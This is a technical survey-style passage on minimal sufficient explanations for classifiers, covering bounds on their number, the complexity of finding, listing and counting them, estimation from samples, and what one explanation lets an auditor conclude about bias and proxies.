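The six-reduct table has four rows, and none of its reducts has more than three features. In most datasets the rows far outnumber the features, so a limit based on the number of rows helps mainly with data such as gene measurements, which often have far more features than rows.

### Features the classifier ignores

If the features are independent and f depends on only k of them, the upper limit falls to C(k, ⌊k/2⌋). Adding a feature that f doesn't use splits each group of inputs into parts with the same chance of class 1, so the score doesn't change and no minimal reason includes that feature. If the features are not independent, a minimal reason can include a feature that f doesn't use, as happened with the monthly income figure in the bank example.

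A decision tree with L leaves and yes/no tests has L − 1 tests, so it depends on at most L − 1 features. If the features are independent, the tree has at most C(L−1, ⌊(L−1)/2⌋) minimal global reasons. For a tree with 11 leaves, this bound is 252, even if the data has 500 features. For a tree with 100 leaves, the bound is about 5 × 10^28, which is too large to be useful.

Some trees reach this limit. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who meet all 20 of its conditions. A tree can test the conditions one at a time and reject the applicant at the first failure, so it needs only 21 leaves. Suppose also that the conditions are independent and applicants meet each one with probability 2^(−1/20), or about 96.6%, so the bank approves half of all applicants.

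Let S contain m of the conditions. Applicants who fail any of these are always refused. Those who meet all m are approved with probability q, and they make up 1/(2q) of all applicants, since half of applicants are approved. Two random applicants from this group get different decisions with probability 2q(1−q). Multiplying by the group's share gives 1 − q, so v(S) = q = 2^(m/20 − 1).

| Threshold δ | Conditions in each minimal reason | Number of minimal reasons |
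|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 184,756 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 1,140 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 |
| above about 0.966 | 20 | 1 |

At δ = 0.7, this small tree has as many minimal reasons as any classifier with 20 features can have.

### When a high threshold restores uniqueness

The last row of the table is an example of a general rule. The influence of a yes/no feature is the chance that flipping it flips the answer for a random input. If all inputs are equally likely, and I is the smallest influence among the features f depends on, there is exactly one minimal global reason whenever

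δ > 1 − I/2.

To see why, let S contain every feature except i. Each group then has two inputs, which differ only in feature i. If flipping i flips the answer, two random draws from the group agree half the time; otherwise, they always agree. The score of S is therefore 1 minus half the influence of i. The formula for the gain from adding a feature, which Bassan and colleagues use to prove that the score never falls, gives the same result.

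Any other set without i is contained in S, so it can't score higher. If δ is above 1 − I/2, every reason must include all the features f depends on. Those features together score 1, so they form the only minimal reason.

For the loan rule, a feature matters when the other two differ, which happens half the time. So I = 1/2 and the limit is 0.75, as in the earlier table of scores. For a majority rule on five features, a feature matters when the other four split two and two, which happens in 6 of their 16 combinations. So I = 0.375 and the limit is 0.8125.

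If f depends on k features, flipping any one of them must change the answer for at least one of the 2^(k−1) combinations of the others. I is therefore at least 2^(1−k), and any δ above 1 − 2^(−k) restores uniqueness. This threshold is 0.99902 for ten features, but for 30 features it is within one billionth of 1.

If the features are independent but not evenly split, omitting a feature with influence J loses 2a(1−a)J instead of J/2, where a is the probability that the feature is a yes. In the earlier example where 90% of loan applicants have a clean record, omitting the record loses only 0.09, so the rule guarantees a single minimal reason above 0.91. There can also be a single minimal reason below that limit, since {1,2} is the only one between 0.75 and 0.91.

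Nor does the count always rise as δ falls. The classifier f = x1 or (x2 and x3) has influences of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 when all inputs are equally likely, so its limit is 0.875:

| Threshold δ | Minimal global reasons |
|---|---|
| above 0.875 | {1,2,3} |
| above 0.8125, up to 0.875 | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| above 0.625, up to 0.8125 | {1} |
| above 0.5625, up to 0.625 | {1} and {2,3} |
| above 0.53125, up to 0.5625 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
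| up to 0.53125 | the empty set |

Someone who lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.8 gets a shorter explanation that is also unique.

### Interchangeable features drive the count

Two features are interchangeable if swapping them changes neither the classifier's answers nor the probabilities of the inputs. Such a swap turns any minimal reason into a minimal reason. So if g features are interchangeable and one minimal reason contains j of them, there are at least C(g, j) minimal reasons. For example, if a minimal reason contains five of ten interchangeable features, there are at least 251 others.

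This number is large only when an explanation contains some of the interchangeable features but not all. In the parity classifiers described earlier, all the features that matter are interchangeable, but the only minimal reason above δ = 1/2 contains all of them, so swapping two leaves it unchanged. Flipping any of these features always flips the answer, so I = 1 and the influence rule gives the same threshold, 1 − I/2 = 1/2. In a majority rule, by contrast, each feature on its own gives a little information about the answer, and any other feature can take its place.

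The size of the model matters much less. A decision tree for the parity of 20 features has to test all 20 on every path, because flipping an untested feature would change the parity. The tree needs 1,048,576 leaves but has only one minimal reason at δ = 0.7, whereas the bank's tree has 21 leaves and 184,756 minimal reasons.

A large group of interchangeable features also has no effect on the count if minimal reasons can leave the whole group out. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) describe a linear classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1 each, and the total must reach 1,250 for class 1. When every feature is yes, a minimal local reason under certainty consists of the first feature and any 250 of the other 999, so there are more than 10^242 minimal reasons.

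Subercaseaux and colleagues use the example to show how much a probability threshold can shorten an explanation. With only the first feature fixed, the answer stays the same with probability at least 0.999999. At that threshold, {1} is also the only minimal local reason, because unless the first feature is fixed, the answer stays the same at most half the time.

The global result is similar. If all inputs are equally likely, the first feature alone scores within 10^(−50) of 1, and every set without it scores barely more than 0.5, so {1} is the only minimal global reason for almost any δ between those values. If certainty is required, the only minimal global reason contains all 1,000 features.

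The count can be large even if the features aren't exactly interchangeable, as long as every set of a given size scores at least δ and every set with one feature fewer scores below δ. The majority rule on 21 features has a gap between the scores of sets of ten and sets of eleven, so at δ = 0.67 its features could differ slightly in importance without reducing the count.

### Explanations of single decisions

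Subset-minimal reasons for a single decision also form an antichain, with or without a probability threshold, so the same upper bound applies to them. Many classifiers stay well below it. Audemard and colleagues prove that a decision tree with n features and a depth of only log₂(n+1) can give an input at least ⌊(3/2)^((n+1)/2)⌋ minimal reasons. They state this for every input, but it fails for some. With three features, the lower bound is 2, but every tree of depth two gives some input only one minimal reason.

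One can calculate the exact count for the most favourable input to a balanced tree that uses a different feature for every test. Suppose this input has *a* minimal reasons. A tree one level deeper has a new test above two copies of the original, with different features in each copy. If both copies return the same class for the new input, a minimal reason can either include the new feature and a reason from the copy on the input's path, which gives *a* possibilities, or leave out the new feature and combine a reason from each copy, which gives *a*². The count therefore grows from *a* to *a* + *a*² with each level: 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. The tree with 1,806 minimal reasons has 31 features, for which the ceiling is 300,540,195.

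When explanations must meet a probability threshold, programs often check only that a set meets it and that removing any one feature makes the set fail. For single decisions, a set that passes this check may not be subset-minimal, so the ceiling doesn't cover such sets. In the earlier example from Arenas and colleagues, both {1,2,3} and the empty set pass. An ordering of the features that starts with 1, 2, 3 begins with both sets, so the proof fails.

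A simpler argument still gives a limit of 2^(n−1). Each set that lacks feature 1 forms a pair with the set obtained by adding it. At most one set in each pair can qualify, because if the smaller set passes, the larger one doesn't need feature 1. There are 2^(n−1) pairs, so at most that many sets qualify.

The number of these sets can exceed Sperner's ceiling. The tree in the example returns 0 when exactly one of its three features is 0. Extend it to 12 features by returning 0 when the number of zeros is 1, 4, 7 or 10, and consider the input with 1 everywhere, a threshold of 2/3 and equally likely inputs. The probability of the same class depends only on how many features are fixed:

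| Features fixed | Probability of the same class | Passes 2/3? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | yes |
| 11 | 0.5 | no |
| 6 | 0.6719 | yes |
| 5 | 0.6641 | no |
| 0 | 0.6667 (just above 2/3) | yes |

Only the full set, the empty set and the 924 sets of six features qualify. That makes 926 sets, two more than the ceiling for 12 features. Only the empty set is subset-minimal. The same construction with 24 features gives 2,973,350 sets, against a ceiling of 2,704,156. As the number of features grows through multiples of 12, the share of all subsets that qualify approaches one sixth, while the ceiling as a share of all subsets shrinks towards zero.

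This example depends on a carefully chosen threshold. In the decision-tree experiments mentioned earlier, nearly all the sets that passed the single-removal test were also subset-minimal.

Arenas and colleagues show that the two notions agree for monotone classifiers. A classifier is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0, as in the loan rule. Suppose the features are independent, an input has class 1, and a set S and a smaller set T inside it both meet the threshold. If S contains a feature outside T whose value is 0, removing that feature can't lower the chance of class 1. If all the extra features have value 1, the set left after removing one of them scores at least as high as T. In both cases S still meets the threshold after losing one feature, so it fails the single-removal test. The same argument works for class 0 with the values reversed.

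## Finding one, listing all, and estimating the list from data

Finding one minimal global explanation is often quick, even for a classifier that has millions of them. Finding the smallest one, listing them all, or counting them can take far longer. A program that works from a sample of inputs can also get the list wrong.

### Deleting features one at a time

The deletion method also works with a probability threshold. It drops a feature whenever the agreement score v stays at δ or above. For the loan rule at δ = 0.75, with all eight applicants equally likely, it runs as follows:

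1. The full set {1,2,3} scores 1.
2. Without income, {2,3} scores 0.75, which meets the threshold, so the method drops income.
3. Without debt, {3} scores 0.625, so debt stays.
4. Without the repayment record, {2} scores 0.625, so the record stays and the output is {2,3}.

The method always drops the first feature it tries and keeps the other two. Starting with debt gives {1,3}, and starting with the repayment record gives {1,2}. One pass is enough because a removal that fails once would also fail later, when the set is smaller.

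Any minimal reason can be found by first trying to remove every feature outside it. Those removals all succeed because the remaining set still contains the reason, and then no other feature can be removed. For the majority rule on 21 features at δ = 2/3, a random order returns each of the 352,716 minimal reasons with equal probability. For other classifiers, some reasons are more likely than others. For example, at δ = 0.6, f = x1 or (x2 and x3) has the minimal reasons {1} and {2,3}. Four of the six possible orders return {1} and two return {2,3}.

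Bassan and colleagues use a version that always removes the feature whose removal leaves the highest score. Ties still require an arbitrary choice, and on the loan rule all three first removals tie at 0.75. If 90% of applicants have a clean record, {1,2} scores higher than the other pairs, so this version always returns it, even though {1,3} and {2,3} are still minimal reasons at δ = 0.75.

The paper's printed pseudocode has a small error. Its loop continues only while the lowest score after a removal is at least δ, so it stops as soon as one feature is indispensable, even if others could still be removed. One example is the bank that also records whether an application came online and whether it came on a weekday, but ignores both. At δ = 0.9, dropping either ignored feature leaves a score of 1, but dropping income leaves 0.75, so the printed loop stops immediately and returns all five features.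 The test should use the highest score, so that the loop continues while any feature can be removed. It then drops the two ignored features and returns {1,2,3}. The paper's proof assumes this corrected version, so the results below still hold.

### Why finding one is fast

The method computes at most about n²/2 scores, so its speed depends on how hard v is to compute. Bassan and colleagues describe two cases in which the whole search takes polynomial time.

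The first is a decision tree with independent features. For each pair of leaves that return the same class, an algorithm computes the probability that two inputs with the same values on S reach those leaves, and adds up the results. A tree for the loan rule can test income, then debt, and then the record if the first two answers differ, which gives six leaves. For S = {1,2}, both inputs can reach the "two yeses" leaf or the "two noes" leaf, each with probability 1/4. Each of the other four leaves adds 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, because both inputs must also have the right record. The total is 0.75, as before. The same approach works for a list of rules if no two rules can apply to the same input.

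The second case is any model that runs in polynomial time, provided the only inputs considered are the rows of a dataset. A program runs the model once on each row, groups the rows by their values on S, and counts the classes in each group. With 10,000 rows and 50 features, one pass in a fixed order takes 10,000 runs of the model and 50 rounds of counting. This also works for neural networks, although searching the full input space is coNP-complete for them when the answer must be certain.

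However, the result can reflect the dataset more than the model. If a feature has a different value in every row, as an exact income might, each group contains a single row and the score is 1, so that feature alone counts as a perfect explanation of any model. Sorting incomes into a few bands avoids the problem.

Finding a subset-minimal explanation of a single decision is much harder. Arenas and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard for decision trees, even when all inputs are equally likely. Bassan and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles (combinations of many decision trees), even if the dataset has only one row.

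The proof starts from a logical formula that is false when all its variables are true. The classifier returns 1 if the formula is true or if every feature is 1. Every feature is 1 in the input to explain and 0 in the dataset's only row. A set S that leaves out some features is therefore an explanation exactly when setting the features in S to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the formula true. Finding a minimal explanation thus shows whether the formula can be true, and deciding that is NP-complete.

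This proof creates hybrid inputs by filling in the free features from the dataset's row, while the global score compares only rows that already match on S. The two results therefore use different readings of the definition. The contrast between local and global explanation is more convincing for decision trees with independent features, where both readings give the same probabilities.

### Finding a smallest explanation

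The deletion method can miss the smallest reason. In the six-reduct table, deleting features 2, 4 and 6 first leaves {1,3,5}, although {2,4} is enough. Finding the smallest reason on a dataset is NP-hard even at δ = 1. Reducts are the minimal hitting sets of the discernibility sets, where a hitting set shares at least one feature with every discernibility set. Any collection of feature sets can be the discernibility sets of some table with an all-zero row, so the task includes the hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete.

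Bassan and colleagues look for approximate answers instead. Their method starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. (As printed, it stops one feature too early. On the loan rule at δ = 0.75 it would return a single feature with a score of 0.625.) How well such a method works depends on how a feature's contribution changes as the set grows:

- A score is **submodular** if a feature never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. These are diminishing returns.
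- A score is **supermodular** if a feature never adds less to the larger set.

For the loan rule, v rises from 0.5 to 0.625, 0.75 and 1, so the last feature adds the most. Bassan and colleagues prove that v is supermodular whenever the features are independent. When all inputs are equally likely, this follows from the Fourier expansion. Adding feature t to S raises v by half the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain t and otherwise use only features in S, and a larger S allows more of these terms.

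The pattern can fail when features are dependent. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier returns feature 1, which is correlated with feature 2. Feature 2 alone raises the score from 0.52 to 0.60 but adds nothing once feature 1 is in the set.

The paper also defines a contrastive score, the probability that two inputs get different classes given that they match on every feature outside S. It equals 1 minus the v of the features outside S, and it is submodular when the features are independent. For the loan rule, it rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 as S grows.

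For this contrastive score, Bassan and colleagues conclude from Wolsey's 1982 theorem on submodular functions that, on a dataset with N rows, the greedy set is at most O(ln N) times as large as the smallest one. For sufficient reasons, their bound has an extra term that depends on the score's curvature, which compares how much a feature adds to the score when it is added last with how much it adds when it is added first. Both guarantees assume independent features. For explanations of single decisions, they prove that no bounded approximation is possible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

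The independence assumption removes most of the value of these guarantees. If the features in a dataset are independent, every combination of their observed values must appear in it. With k yes/no features that vary, that takes at least 2^k rows, so a dataset of 1,000 rows can have at most nine such features. A program can then score all 512 subsets of these features and find the smallest explanation exactly.

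The guarantee for sufficient reasons has a further problem, because adding features one at a time can miss a pair that is useful only together. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when exactly one of features 1 and 2 is 1, and also whenever features 3, 4 and 5 are all 1. With all inputs equally likely, {1,2} scores 0.89. But neither feature adds anything without the other, while features 3, 4 and 5 each add a little. At δ = 0.85, the greedy method therefore adds 3, 4 and 5 first and ends with all five features. Replacing those three features with a longer list can make the greedy set arbitrarily large, while {1,2} remains sufficient. The paper's proof first discards as redundant every feature that adds nothing on its own, which here would remove 1 and 2, the two features that matter most. The deletion method, guided by the scores, finds {1,2}.

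At δ = 1, a guarantee holds without independence. Let P be the number of pairs of rows with different classes. The number of these pairs that a set of features tells apart is submodular for any dataset, so Wolsey's theorem applies. Repeatedly adding the feature that separates the most remaining pairs therefore gives a set at most 1 + ln P times the smallest size. With 1,000 rows and two classes, P is at most 250,000, so the factor is at most about 13.4.

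### Listing every explanation

On a dataset at δ = 1, a simple algorithm lists the minimal hitting sets by taking the discernibility sets one at a time. Hitting sets that already share a feature with the new set stay as they are. The others gain one feature from it in every possible way, and the algorithm then discards any set that contains another. For the six-reduct table, it produces these lists:

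| Discernibility set added | Minimal hitting sets so far |
|---|---|
| {1,2} | {1}, {2} |
| {2,3,4} | {2}, {1,3}, {1,4} |
| {4,5,6} | {1,4}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {2,6}, {1,3,5}, {1,3,6} |

When δ is below 1, blocking sets replace discernibility sets. A set of features is blocking if the features outside it together score less than δ. A set meets the threshold exactly when it shares a feature with every blocking set. For the loan rule at δ = 0.75, the three pairs of features are both the minimal blocking sets and the minimal hitting sets of those blocking sets.

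A program can find the blocking sets as it goes. In each round, it picks a candidate that shares a feature with every blocking set found so far and contains none of the reasons found so far. If the candidate meets the threshold, deletion shrinks it to a new minimal reason. If not, the program adds every feature it can while the set still fails, and the features left out form a new blocking set. The list is complete when no candidate remains. The loan rule takes six rounds. The majority rule on 21 features takes 705,432 rounds at δ = 2/3, because it has as many minimal blocking sets as minimal reasons.

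Since the list can be exponentially long, researchers compare the running time with the length of the output. An algorithm is output-polynomial if its total time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list. An incremental algorithm also returns the first k answers in time polynomial in k and the input size, so a user can stop early.

*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (De Colnet and Marquis, 2023) gives an incremental algorithm for listing prime implicants, the minimal rules that guarantee a class. It works for a family of circuits that includes decision trees and free binary decision diagrams, and it builds a classifier's rules from those of its branches. For example, a loan tree that tests income first might have two approval rules on its high-income branch, "low debt" and "clean record", and one on its low-income branch, "low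 debt and clean record". Neither high-income rule guarantees approval on the low-income branch, so each gains the requirement "high income". The low-income rule guarantees approval on both branches, so it doesn't need to mention income. The result is the three approval rules given earlier. No branch has more rules than the whole classifier, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one.

Listing the sufficient reasons for one input seems to be harder, even for a decision tree, because only some of the rules fit that input. De Colnet and Marquis show that an output-polynomial algorithm for this task would give one for listing minimal hitting sets. Whether such an algorithm exists was still a long-standing open question in 2023. The same question applies directly to listing reducts, because any collection of sets can be the discernibility sets of a table.

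A formula can sometimes replace the list. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, study the "complete reason" for a decision, a formula that covers all its sufficient reasons at once. Their example is Luna, a college applicant who passed the entrance exam and has good grades, work experience, an earlier application and a rich hometown. The complete reason for her admission has four parts:

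- she passed the exam or has good grades;
- she passed the exam or has work experience;
- she comes from a rich hometown;
- she has applied before, has good grades or has work experience.

Luna has four minimal sufficient reasons, and the third line immediately shows that all of them include her hometown. A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons even when its complete reason is short. Darwiche and Ji also give an output-polynomial algorithm for finding the shortest contrastive reasons of such formulas, but they show that finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard.

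Tran points out that discernibility sets provide a similar formula for reducts. In the earlier example with ten copied features, ten lines of the form "the original or its copy" describe all 1,024 reducts.

### Counting without listing

Symmetry can make counting easy. If the features fall into two groups of 50 interchangeable features, a program only has to score one set for each pair of group counts, which is 51² = 2,601 sets instead of 2^100.

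Without such symmetry, counting is probably infeasible. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem would also solve every NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

Counting reducts is #P-hard, because counting the minimal vertex covers of a graph, a standard #P-complete problem, can be turned into counting reducts. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. The corresponding dataset has one feature per point, an all-zero row in class 0 and, for each line, a row in class 1 with ones at its two ends. The discernibility sets that involve the all-zero row are exactly the lines, so the reducts are the minimal vertex covers. The classifier behind this table can be as simple as returning 1 when any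 feature is 1. Reducts are the minimal global δ-sufficient reasons on a dataset at δ = 1, so counting those is #P-hard too.

Bassan and colleagues bound the number of minimal reasons but don't study how hard it is to compute. A further argument, which is not in their paper, shows that counting is also #P-hard below δ = 1, even for small decision trees with independent features. Take the bank that approves only applicants who meet all its conditions. Give each condition a whole-number weight w, and let applicants meet it with probability 2^(−w/W), where W is the total of all the weights. (Rounding these probabilities finely enough doesn't affect the argument.) The bank then approves half of all applicants, and the earlier calculation gives

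v(S) = 2^(w(S)/W − 1),

where w(S) is the total weight of S. A set therefore meets the threshold exactly when its weight reaches a target fixed by δ.

Counting the minimal sets that reach a target can be used to count the solutions to a subset-sum problem. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the required total is 11. Doubling the numbers gives weights of 6, 10 and 16, to which we add one condition with weight 1, and we set the target at 23. The minimal sets then have weights {10,16} and {6,16,1}. A minimal set includes the weight 1 only if its other weights add up to exactly 22, which means that the original numbers add up to 11. There are two minimal sets when the extra condition is available and one when it is removed, so the difference, 1, is the number of solutions. Counting subset-sum solutions is #P-complete, so counting minimal reasons is #P-hard for these trees, although the deletion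 method finds one quickly.

### Estimating the list from a sample

A dataset is often only a sample of the possible inputs. Tran asks how many random rows are needed to recover the true reducts and core, assuming that the features determine the class, as they do for a classifier.

Every feature in the sample's core is also in the true core, because two sampled rows with different classes differ only in that feature, and both rows belong to the population. The sample's core may still miss some features of the true core.

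Sample reducts are less reliable, but they can be wrong only by having too few features. Removing any feature from one makes it fail even on the sampled rows.

Tran's main example is the population described earlier, in which 100 has class 1 and 000, 001 and 111 have class 0. The true reducts are {1,2} and {1,3}, and the core is {1}. Suppose 000 and 100 each make up a quarter of the population, 111 makes up 0.1%, and 001 makes up the rest. The sample gives the right core once it contains 000 and 100, but until 111 appears, feature 1 alone seems enough to determine the class. A 99% chance of the right answer requires 19 rows for the core and 4,603 for the full family of reducts. Halving the frequency of 111 would roughly double the second number and leave the first unchanged.

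A better estimator can't avoid this. Even when the population is known to be one of three candidates, an estimator needs at least 3,911 rows to identify the family with 99% reliability, because only a row for 111 reveals its class.

An analyst can run a classifier to find the class of 111 but may still not know whether 111 can occur. Tran's more general theorem covers this case. The analyst lists the conceivable inputs with their classes, marks those known to occur, and sets a minimum probability for each one if it occurs. If that minimum is 2% for 111 and 25% for the other three, 99% reliability takes between 14 and 23 rows for the core and between 194 and 317 for the family. If the analyst knows that 111 occurs, 14 to 23 rows are enough for the family as well. Asking an expert about unusual but possible inputs can therefore save a lot of sampling.

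Rare rows matter less when other rows show the same distinction. In another of Tran's examples, with the same two reducts, the rarest input has probability 5%. Two separate pairs of rows show that a reduct must include feature 2 or 3, so the sample misses this only if it lacks a row from each pair. The most likely way is to miss two inputs with a combined probability of 15%. Recovering the family with 99% reliability therefore takes 29 rows, compared with about 90 if it depended on a single input with probability 5%.

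Tran also drew repeated samples from each of the seven public datasets described earlier to see whether recovering the core and recovering the family take different numbers of rows. In the six datasets with a single reduct, both took the same number. For the car evaluations, for example, 346 rows gave at least a 95% chance of recovering either. The tic-tac-toe data took 1,916 rows for the family, but its core is empty and can be recovered from any sample. A meaningful gap could appear in data with several reducts and a non-empty core, but none of the seven datasets has both. The study therefore leaves open how common such gaps are.

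These guarantees don't carry over to thresholds below 1. Every pair of features in the loan rule scores exactly 0.75, but in a sample one pair might score 0.76 and the other two 0.74. At δ = 0.75, the first pair would be the only minimal reason in the sample, and both of that pair's features would wrongly appear to be in the core. A threshold of 0.7 would avoid this in a reasonably large sample, because it is well away from the true scores of 0.625 and 0.75. Bassan and colleagues list guaranteeing minimality with estimated scores as an open problem.

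## What a reader can conclude from one explanation among many

Suppose a bank asks five yes/no questions and approves applicants who answer yes to at least three. If all 32 combinations of answers are equally likely, any two features have an agreement score of about 0.641, and any single feature has a score of about 0.570. At δ = 0.64, the minimal global reasons are therefore the ten pairs of features. One program may print {1,2} and another {3,4}, which share no features.

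### What one set shows

A reader who sees {1,2} can conclude that two random applicants with the same answers to questions 1 and 2 get the same decision with probability at least 0.64. The reader also knows that the probability is below 0.64 if the applicants are only known to match on one of the two questions.

The explanation doesn't imply that the bank ignores the other three answers or that the first two matter most. Changing any one of the five answers reverses the decision for 37.5% of applicants. The guarantee is also weak, because someone who knows only the first two answers can guess the decision correctly 69% of the time.

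A high threshold limits how much an omitted feature can matter. When all inputs are equally likely, the link between scores and influence described earlier limits an omitted feature's influence to 2(1 − δ). At δ = 0.95, changing an omitted feature changes the answer for at most 10% of inputs. At δ = 0.64, the limit is 72%, so the reader can conclude very little about the feature's importance.

The same printed set means different things in different settings:

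| Setting | A feature in the set | A feature left out |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, every input possible | the classifier uses it | the classifier ignores it |
| Threshold below 1, independent features | the classifier uses it | the classifier may use it |
| Certainty with impossible inputs, or a threshold below 1 with dependent features | it may only stand in for a feature the classifier uses | the classifier may use it |

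A reader therefore needs to know the threshold and which inputs the program considered, as well as the list of features.

Biradar, Izza and colleagues make the same point about single decisions in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*. In their example, a lender approves anyone over 20 who wants the loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than $50,000 in the bank. An applicant who qualifies in all three ways has three minimal local reasons: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. If the lender reports only the first, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score played any part, even though it is enough for approval by itself and age is enough only in combination with purpose.

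### When the printed set omits a protected attribute

An auditor may use an explanation to check whether a model uses sex or another protected attribute. Darwiche and Hirth give a college-admissions example in which a single explanation can miss this. The classifier admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so her admission has two minimal reasons, {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}, and only the second includes a protected attribute.

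Darwiche and Hirth prove two rules that apply here:

- A decision depends on protected features exactly when every one of its minimal reasons contains one.
- A classifier makes at least one such decision exactly when some minimal reason, for some applicant, contains a protected feature.

If the college prints {grades, exam}, Lisa's admission didn't depend on her hometown, because anyone with her grades and exam result gets in. But the auditor can't tell from this whether the classifier is biased in other cases. If the college prints {grades, hometown}, the explanation proves that the classifier is biased. The classifier admits Heather, who has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, but rejects Nancy, who differs from Heather only in her hometown.

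If one global reason under certainty contains no protected features, the classifier gives the same class to any two possible inputs that differ only in protected features. But when some inputs are impossible, a protected feature in such a reason doesn't prove bias, because it may only stand in for another feature.

The six-reduct table shows how easily one run can miss a feature. Its minimal reasons are {1,4}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {2,6}, {1,3,5} and {1,3,6}. Suppose feature 3 is the applicant's sex and the classifier returns 1 when at least two features are 1. If a program tries to delete each feature in a random order, its output includes feature 3 in 122 of the 720 orders, or 17%. An auditor would need 25 independent runs for a 99% chance of seeing feature 3. Trying feature 3 last doesn't guarantee that it stays, since the order 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3 leaves {2,6}. The omission matters if the classifier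 is used on new inputs, because it gives 100000 and 101000 different classes although they differ only in sex.

With a threshold δ below 1, even the full list of minimal reasons can omit a protected attribute that the classifier uses. Suppose a bank approves every high-income applicant except members of a group that makes up 5% of applicants. Half the applicants have a high income, both inside and outside the group. Income alone scores 0.9525, while group membership alone scores 0.525. At δ = 0.95 the only minimal global reason is {income}, although the bank refuses every member of the group. There are no other explanations to list, so an auditor has to test the effect of group membership directly.

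### Proxies

An explanation can also omit a protected attribute but include features that reveal it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) illustrates this with a model based on a German credit dataset. The model rates Yahya, a male applicant, as a good risk. His explanation includes his age, savings, marital status, the length of his last loan and the purpose of the new one, but not his gender. However, Yahya is single and wants the loan to buy a car, and the dataset contains no single woman who wants a loan for a car, so the explanation applies only to men.

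Sonna and Grastien call an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected attribute but every real person it covers has the same value of that attribute. They also prove that whenever the known constraints allow a proxy, one can construct two models that make the same decision about every real person, even though only one is biased by Darwiche and Hirth's older test. The result of that test can therefore depend on a model's decisions about people who don't exist.

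Their conclusion that Yahya owes his rating primarily to his gender goes further than this evidence supports. Their basic definition requires an explanation to hold for every combination of feature values, so the model would also approve a single woman with the same values who wanted a car loan. The constraint holds in the dataset but not in the world, where such women exist. They define a decision as biased only if all its explanations are, so one explanation can't establish bias.

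Their test depends on feature values, so it doesn't apply directly to a global reason, which is a set of features without values. A similar check is to treat sex as the class to predict and compute the agreement score of the printed features. If the score is much higher than the empty set's, these features largely reveal an applicant's sex, but this doesn't prove that the classifier uses them to infer sex.

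### Evidence about readers

Finding out whether people misread these explanations requires testing them on people, but the papers on multiple explanations mostly rely on examples. Biradar and colleagues reason about what a user can infer but don't test it on anyone. Bounia, Goliot and Chafik had no real users for *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees*, so they simulated users' preferences with numerical weights. The user studies described earlier measured how an explanation's complexity affects speed, satisfaction and accuracy.

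None of these experiments tests how readers interpret minimal global sets. Researchers could test this by showing some participants one set, others several, and others two sets with no features in common, then asking everyone which features the model uses. The results could show whether a warning that other explanations exist prevents the mistakes described above or only confuses people.

Such a test would have to distinguish between several explanations of one model and several equally accurate models that work differently. If a bank has several such models, one might approve an applicant whom another would refuse, so the choice of model can affect who gets a loan. If the bank has only one model, the decision is the same whichever explanation it gives.

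Under certainty, each minimal reason is enough to build a smaller model that gives the same answers on every possible input. The six-reduct table therefore yields six such models, which may disagree on inputs outside the table. With a threshold below 1, a smaller model can also disagree with the original on ordinary inputs. The best model that uses only features 1 and 2 of the five-question bank makes the wrong decision for 31% of applicants.

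### Core, union, smallest set and frequency

Instead of printing one minimal reason, a program could summarise all of them. Here is what four simple summaries give for the six-reduct table:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Core: features in every reason | none |
| Union: features in at least one reason | all six |
| Smallest reason | a tie between {1,4}, {2,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} |
| Frequency: how many reasons contain each feature | three for features 1 and 2, two for each of the others |

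A feature belongs to the core exactly when all the other features together score below δ, so a program can find the core by computing only one score per feature. If the core is empty, no single feature is indispensable to the classifier's answers, but features can still matter.

The union comes closer to what an auditor wants because it includes every feature that appears in any minimal reason. On a dataset at δ = 1, it consists of the features in discernibility sets that contain no other discernibility set. A program can find these features by comparing rows, without listing any explanations.

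The union is harder to compute below δ = 1, where deciding whether a feature belongs to it is NP-hard even for small decision trees with independent features. This follows from the subset-sum construction used earlier for counting, in which the extra condition with weight 1 belongs to some minimal reason exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. The union can also omit features that the classifier uses, as it does for the bank that refuses one group.

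Choosing the smallest reason shortens the explanation, but the choice is often still arbitrary because several reasons tie for smallest. Four of the six candidates tie in the table, and all ten pairs tie in the five-question bank. None of the smallest reasons in the table includes feature 3, so a reader would never see it.

A feature's frequency is the share of explanations that include it. Computing it exactly can be as hard as counting the explanations, as the subset-sum construction also shows. Estimating it from repeated runs gives a biased answer. For example, feature 3 belongs to a third of the reducts but appears in only 17% of random runs.

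Copies of a feature also distort the count. Suppose a classifier needs features 1 and 2, and the data contains nine exact copies of feature 2. Then there are ten minimal reasons, each containing feature 1 and one version of feature 2. Feature 1 appears in all ten and each version of feature 2 in only one, although the classifier needs both pieces of information equally.

### Importance scores

Biradar and colleagues turn the list of minimal reasons for a decision into a score for each feature. Two of their three scores come from research on voting power, where a minimal winning coalition plays the part of a minimal reason:

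- The Holler-Packel index counts the reasons that contain the feature, so it equals the frequency.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but a reason with k features adds only 1/k to each feature's score.
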